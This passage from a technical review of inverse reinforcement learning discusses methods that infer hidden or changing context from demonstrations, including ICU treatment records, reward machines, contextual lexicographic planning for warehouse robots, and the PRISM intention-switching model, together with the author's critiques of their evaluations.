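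The medical tests used a simulator of brain tumour chemotherapy, with 30 monthly decisions, and real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The records contain 14 clinical measurements and the time. Each hour, the doctors chose fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure, both or neither. The researchers hid some of the measurements and compared the results.

| Data | What the learner sees | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
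|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

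The adjustment, in the last column, is the important result. It grew as the researchers hid more useful information and barely changed when they added measurements that hardly predict treatment. In the cancer simulator, the method also found where the information was missing. Ordinary IRL, given only the time, made most of its mistakes around months 3, 9 and 22, and the large adjustments were near those months.

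The gain in matched actions is much weaker evidence. The program fits each patient's adjustment to the treatments that patient received, so it could not have predicted them. In intensive care, it matched slightly more actions when given only the time than when given everything. Because the program is fitted to the treatments it is tested on, it is also misleading to compare its 90% with the 50–60% that earlier methods achieved on this task, as Benac and colleagues do.

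The remaining adjustment of 5.63 is also hard to interpret. It could reflect bedside judgements that nobody recorded, but it could also reflect doctors' different habits or occasional bad choices. The method attributes all of it to missing information because it assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal. A hospital could test that assumption by recording more information, such as the doctor's own assessment of how ill the patient looks. If the adjustments shrank, at least part of the apparent inconsistency came from missing context.

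## Inferring a context for every state (2025 onward)

The tiger stays behind one door until the agent chooses, and a pupil's way of learning lasts the whole school year, but driving priorities can change within a single trip. The car described by Rustagi and colleagues can leave a highway and reach a construction zone within ten minutes. A learner that observes the trip must infer which priorities applied at each point and where they changed, often from only one action per state.

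### Subgoals, norms and stages

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) divides demonstrations into groups of actions and explains each group by a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward when every other state has a reward of zero. The demonstrator is noisily rational and heads for one subgoal at a time, but the learner doesn't know which subgoal each action serves or how many subgoals there are.

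The prior over groupings is a "Chinese restaurant process", named after customers who tend to sit at busy tables. An action joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of actions already there, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant η. If η is 1 and two subgoals already have seven and two actions, the next action joins them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 and starts a new subgoal with probability 0.1. The program then multiplies each of these by the probability of the action under that subgoal.

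Michini and How allow only visited states as subgoals, so the number of planning problems depends on the recording, not the size of the environment. On a grid of 400 squares, solving these problems in advance took 15 seconds. Each round of inference then took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for three older IRL methods. All four methods did about equally well when the demonstrator had a single reward function. In another test, the demonstrator visited four subgoals and returned to the start. Michini and How's method found all four subgoals, while the older methods never settled on a good explanation of the loop.

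However, the method doesn't use the order of the actions, so it doesn't favor keeping the same subgoal from one step to the next. For a state outside the recording, its prediction rule in effect picks the subgoal with the most recorded actions, regardless of where the state is. Michini and How suggest visiting the subgoals in their original order instead. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on robot arms, adds constraints that apply during only part of a task, such as keeping a tool aligned with an axis. It infers them from a single demonstration.

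Social norms also depend on context. For example, the norm of respecting privacy applies when a household robot enters a bathroom, but not when it enters a kitchen. In 2020, Guo, Wang and colleagues gave each norm its own reward function and trained a neural network to estimate how much each norm matters in a given state and context (*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*). The learner can see the context, as it could with the sepsis patients.

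One test was a simulated cocktail party, where a robot waiter heading for the kitchen should serve guests who want something and avoid the others. With five guests who each may or may not want service, there are 32 contexts but only six reward functions, one per guest and one for reaching the kitchen. By the paper's formula, planning for the six separately takes about 170 times less computation per round than adding the context to the state. With ten guests, it takes about 95,000 times less.

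The robot learned from 500 expert trajectories. In a harder test, it drove a supply car that had to meet a marathon runner at one of five supply points, but only when the runner needed a break. It learned to help more reliably than a robot trained on the same data with ordinary Bayesian IRL.

A robot's priorities can also depend on what it has already done. For example, reaching an office earns a reward only if the robot is carrying the coffee someone ordered. A reward machine represents this with a small memory, which here can be "no coffee", "carrying coffee" or "finished", and rules for how each event changes the memory and what reward the event earns. When the state includes both this memory and the robot's position, the reward again depends only on the present state.

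*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) inferred such machines from 100 to 1,000 simulated runs per task. The method takes as input the history before each action, the number of memory states and the possible reward values. It searches for the single most probable machine because an average of several machines has no clear meaning. On the coffee task it recovered the exact machine, and a robot trained on it earned a reward of 0.68 per run, compared with 0.55 for the noisy expert.

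In another task, the expert had to dry off after touching water before it could earn a reward for recharging. The method missed this rule because the expert rarely got wet. The robot still did well because its best route avoided the water, but the mistake would matter on a floor where the robot could not avoid getting wet.

Topper and colleagues' method also requires knowing which squares contain the coffee and the office. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove this requirement in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. If an expert's action probabilities in the same square differ after two histories, those histories must have led to different stages of the task. Their program searches for a reward machine and a labelling of the squares that satisfy all such constraints.

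The program chooses pairs of histories on which the remaining candidates are most evenly split, then checks whether the expert behaves differently after them. On a grid of 16 squares with a pick-up and a drop-off point, it started with more than 150,000 candidates. With the better of two settings, it found the right machine in all 15 runs, apart from the names of its parts, using histories of at most 12 steps. Choosing histories at random did not narrow the candidates usefully even after 20 steps. But the program needs the expert's exact action probabilities after the chosen histories, which a few demonstrations cannot provide.

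### Ranked objectives

Rustagi and colleagues tie the context to the state instead of the history. In their contextual lexicographic Markov decision process, a table called the state-context mapping assigns each state one context. Each context has its own ranking of the objectives and its own reward function for each objective. The ranking is lexicographic, meaning that a lower objective matters only among options that are equally good on all the higher ones.

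| Context in the warehouse | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Quick delivery | Avoiding slips | Keeping out of people's way |
| Caution zone | Avoiding slips | Quick delivery | Keeping out of people's way |
| Worker zone | Keeping out of people's way | Quick delivery | Avoiding slips |

Suppose, as a made-up example, that three routes lead from a fork to the loading bay:

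| Route | Minutes | Slippery tiles | Narrow corridors with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Corridor | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Outer | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In normal operation, the direct route is best because it is the fastest. In a caution zone, the outer and corridor routes tie for the fewest slippery tiles, and the corridor route is best because it is faster. In a worker zone, the direct and outer routes tie for the fewest corridors, and the direct route is best because it is faster.

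Because the ranking is strict, an operator in a caution zone would take the outer route if the corridor closed, even if that route took an hour. Rustagi and colleagues build on *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), which already lets the ranking depend on the state. The 2015 paper also includes "slack", which allows a small loss on a higher-ranked objective to improve a lower-ranked one. Rustagi and colleagues add separate reward functions for each context, an explicit mapping and a way to resolve conflicts between contexts.

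When a state belongs to several contexts, a fixed ranking determines which one applies. In the warehouse, the caution zone ranks first, normal operation second and the worker zone last.

When the mapping from states to contexts is known, the planner computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then takes each state's action from the policy for that state's context. The merged policy can trap the robot in a loop. For example, the normal-operation policy may move the robot from an aisle onto a wet tile, where the caution-zone policy moves it back to the aisle.

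To find such loops, the program gives the goal a value of 1 and works backwards through the merged policy. Any state whose value stays at 0 cannot reach the goal. The program then replans for the lowest-ranked context involved and any below it, keeping the actions of higher-ranked contexts fixed. If a loop remains, the program moves one context up the ranking and tries again. Rustagi and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a policy without such dead ends whenever one exists.

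### From actions to a table of contexts

When nobody knows the mapping, the learner infers it from expert trajectories. It knows everything else, including the environment, the list of contexts, their ranking and their rewards. For a state s, the formula is

P(c | s, r, τ) ∝ Σ P(r | s, a, c) × P(a | s, c, τ) × P(c | τ)

Here τ is the set of expert trajectories, r is a list of rewards with one entry per objective, and the sum runs over all actions a. The first factor is 1 if context c would produce the rewards r, and 0 otherwise. In a visited state, the second factor is 1 if the expert took action a and the policy for c also chooses it, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the prior. The inference procedure, Algorithm 3 in the paper, works as follows:

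1. Compute a policy for each context as if it applied everywhere.
2. For each recorded state and action, list the contexts whose policies choose that action.
3. In visited states, divide the prior equally among the listed contexts and apply the formula.
4. In unvisited states, give every context the same prior and use the action that its own policy would choose.
5. Assign the most probable context to each state, and use the fixed ranking of contexts to break ties.

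Suppose the expert takes the direct route at the fork. The policies for normal operation and the worker zone both choose this route, but the caution zone policy chooses the corridor. The list therefore contains two of the three contexts, and each gets a prior of one half. If the reward factor is 1 for both, their posteriors are also one half each, and the caution zone's is 0. Normal operation ranks higher than the worker zone, which breaks the tie, so the program assigns normal operation to the fork.

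Rustagi and colleagues argue that breaking ties this way puts the most critical objective first, but that depends on the ranking. In their warehouse, the worker zone ranks last and loses every tie, so in this case the tie-break puts speed ahead of keeping out of people's way. The ranking determines which context should take priority when several apply, not which is more likely when the learner can't tell.

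### What the algorithm amounts to

The following points are an analysis of the published algorithm, not results from the paper.

Because both likelihood factors are 0 or 1, an action can only eliminate a context or keep it. An operator who errs on 5% of steps makes about ten mistakes in 200 recorded steps, and each can eliminate the true context for the state where it happens. If the operator takes the outer route, all three contexts have a probability of 0 and the formula gives no answer. The operator may have made a mistake, or may be avoiding both slips and people, and no context on the list puts both ahead of speed. A model that treats the expert as noisily rational would still assign each context some probability.

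Even a perfect expert can cause this problem. Algorithm 3 compares the expert's action with policies that each assume a single context in every state. If the expert follows a merged policy from which the planner has removed the loops, some of its actions may differ from those of the original policy for the true context. The algorithm will then eliminate that context.

The paper's "informed" prior for visited states comes from the same expert actions as the likelihood, so the evidence is used twice. This normally makes a learner overconfident, but it does no harm here because multiplying by 0 or 1 twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the prior is equal across the contexts that remain. Anyone who replaced the zeros and ones with graded probabilities would also have to replace this prior.

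The reward factor is harder to interpret because the trajectories list only states and actions. If the learner could observe the rewards, it could identify the context from them wherever the contexts' reward functions differ, and the expert's actions would add little. If the program instead calculates r from each context, the factor is always 1 and has no effect. Rustagi and colleagues say that without expert data the calculation provides no information about which context to follow, which fits the second reading.

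On that reading, all contexts tie in every unvisited state, so the program assigns those states to the top-ranked context, which in the warehouse is the caution zone. An expert who crosses nine tiles in normal operation provides no evidence about an unvisited tenth tile beside them.

In visited states, every surviving context recommends the expert's action, because contexts that don't are eliminated. The program's choice among them therefore doesn't change what the robot does there. Before the planner removes any loops, the learned policy copies the expert in visited states and follows the top-ranked context's policy everywhere else.

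The inferred contexts affect behaviour only when the planner removes loops or when the task changes. For example, suppose deliveries moved to a bay that is quickest to reach through the corridor. At a fork assigned to normal operation, the robot would head in among the workers, whereas at one assigned to the worker zone it would take another route if possible. Rustagi and colleagues' simulations did not include such a change.

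### Ten trips per environment

They tested the model in three simulated domains: the warehouse, an underwater robot that collects chemical samples while avoiding coral and eddies, and a taxi that prefers roads suited to self-driving and avoids potholes when it has a passenger. Each domain had five instances, and for each one the learner received ten of the simulated expert's trips, which began in random states. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, averaged over 100 trials.

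| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mapping, loops removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned mapping, loops removed | 97.2% ± 1.72 | 96.4% ± 2.24 | 62.8% ± 35.65 |
| True mapping, loops left in | 88.4% | 83% | 95.2% |
| Neural network with weighted objectives | 62.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| 2015 lexicographic model, adapted | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |

In the first two domains, the learned mapping did almost as well as the true one and better than the other methods. On the taxi task, it did worse than all of them. The large standard deviation there (35.65) probably reflects differences between instances, since single trips that either succeed or fail would give about 48 at a success rate of 62.8%. So the taxi probably reached its destination nearly every time in some instances and rarely in others.

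The learned policies had no dead ends in any domain, which means they had some chance of reaching the goal from every state, though that chance can be below 100%. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong contexts, which give the robot the wrong ranking of objectives and the wrong rewards, and they expect more demonstrations to help.

This explanation is plausible, and more demonstrations should help by leaving fewer states unvisited. But they won't break ties in states the expert has visited, because a perfect expert with a fixed policy does the same thing there every time. The paper doesn't report how many states the ten trips covered or how many received the right context, so it's unclear why the taxi task was so much harder. The trips may have covered a smaller share of its states. In unvisited states, the taxi would then have looked for roads suited to self-driving, because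 the context that prioritizes those roads ranks highest.

One of the other baselines puts every state in the top-ranked context, which is also what Algorithm 3 would return with no demonstrations. Comparing this baseline with the learned mapping would show how much the ten trips added. The goal-reaching results don't include it because they cover only methods that plan with several contexts.

Rustagi and colleagues also ran five trials with a small wheeled robot on an indoor course laid out like the warehouse. In the scores below, higher is better.

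| Method | Avoiding slips | Keeping out of people's way |
|---|---|---|
| True mapping, loops removed | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Learned mapping, loops removed | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2015 lexicographic model, adapted | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Neural network with weighted objectives | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| True mapping, loops left in | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The robot never reached its goal with the loops left in, so removing them matters on real hardware. The learned mapping also worked, but five trials are too few to tell whether its small differences from the true mapping are meaningful.

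### Sharing evidence between states

A learner can draw conclusions about unvisited states if it assumes that contexts tend to extend over an area. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and neighbouring states share a context with probability 0.8. One slow trip at a β of 2 raises the probability of a caution zone to 0.88 in the state where the operator made the choice. For the state next door, the probability is

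0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

Under Algorithm 3's uniform prior, the probability would stay at 0.5. The probability is 0.64 two states away and 0.58 three states away, so the evidence weakens with distance. For an unvisited state between two states that each have this much evidence of their own, the probability is 0.88. The Ising prior encodes the same kind of assumption about rewards.

The assumption can also make the learner miss small contexts. Suppose the evidence from a single slippery tile, taken alone, gives a 0.88 probability that it is slippery. If the learner is certain that the tiles on either side are in normal operation, that probability drops to 0.32. The learner could miss the taxi's potholes in the same way. A taxi on a pothole is also in a different context depending on whether it has a passenger, so the learner should treat nearby positions as neighbours only when such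 facts match.

A state's visible features would often indicate its context better than distance would. Rustagi and colleagues define a context by features in the state description, such as slippery tiles or narrow corridors, but Algorithm 3 infers each state's context separately. Suppose every state is slippery, a narrow corridor or neither, and all states of the same type share a context. With three contexts, there are only 27 possible mappings, while a separate choice for each of 100 states allows about 5 × 10⁴⁷. One informative action on a slippery tile would provide evidence about every slippery tile. This works only if the state description includes the features that matter to the expert; otherwise, distance may be the only information available.

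### A context for every moment

A mapping from states to contexts can't represent an expert who visits the same state twice with different aims. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that allows the reward to change over time and searches for the explanation with the fewest changes. This resembles the assumption about neighbouring states, applied to successive moments.

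Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, a paper published in May, infer a probability for each possible intention at every step. Their method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the trip so far from step to step. At step i, the network gives each intention k a weight f, and PRISM combines this with the noisily rational formula:

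P(k at step i) = f(k) × P(a | s, k) / Σ f(j) × P(a | s, j)

The sum runs over all intentions j. Suppose the network gives a thirsty mouse a weight of 0.7 for seeking water and 0.3 for going home. The mouse then makes a turn that has a probability of 0.2 if it wants water and 0.8 if it wants to go home. The probability that it wants water drops to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. In Algorithm 3, the same turn would have eliminated one of the two intentions.

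PRISM also learns the rewards. It repeatedly calculates these probabilities, fits each intention's reward function by weighting each step by its probability under that intention, and retrains the network. A penalty can discourage rapid switching between intentions.

The main test used recordings of ten mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. Water was available at one end, but at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one that looked like exploration. It gave the mice's actual moves in unseen recordings a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL, an earlier method that stores a fixed stretch of recent history in the state. With a single intention, the figure was 42%.

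This comparison probably makes PRISM look better than it is. The network's input at each step includes both the state and the action taken at that step. If the test score uses the network's weights directly, as the paper's description suggests, the input already contains the action to be predicted. This could also help explain why the score kept rising with every intention added in a test on robot arms. Using the action is reasonable for dividing up a finished recording, though PRISM then uses it twice, once in the network and once in the formula.

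The robot recordings came from people steering the arms remotely. Without labels, PRISM divided the recordings into four intentions: approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Sheng and colleagues chose four because with more the segments became too short to interpret, so the tidy result is partly due to that choice.

In a simulated grid with known ground truth, an agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. PRISM's probabilities tracked this hidden build-up of frustration. PRISM recovered the reward for giving up better than the other methods, but a method that fits only one reward function came closer to the reward for the original goal.

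PRISM learned from 119,000 recorded mouse steps, far more data than a few demonstrations provide. It had to learn three reward functions and a rule for switching between them, while Algorithm 3 is given the rewards. Using PRISM's graded formula with known rewards and a simple assumption about how often contexts change would leave much less to learn, and might work with only a few trips.

PRISM also needs the finished recording, so it can't yet track a person's intentions as they act. Sheng and colleagues tried a version with an explicit probability of switching, which could make real-time tracking possible. It predicted behaviour about equally well but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret.

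*Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) describes early work on contexts that change over time and that robots can only partly observe. Several robots would then have to infer the contexts together as they work. For example, if a spill makes a warehouse floor slippery in the morning but dries by the afternoon, a mapping learned from the morning's trips would still send robots around the floor after it is safe again.
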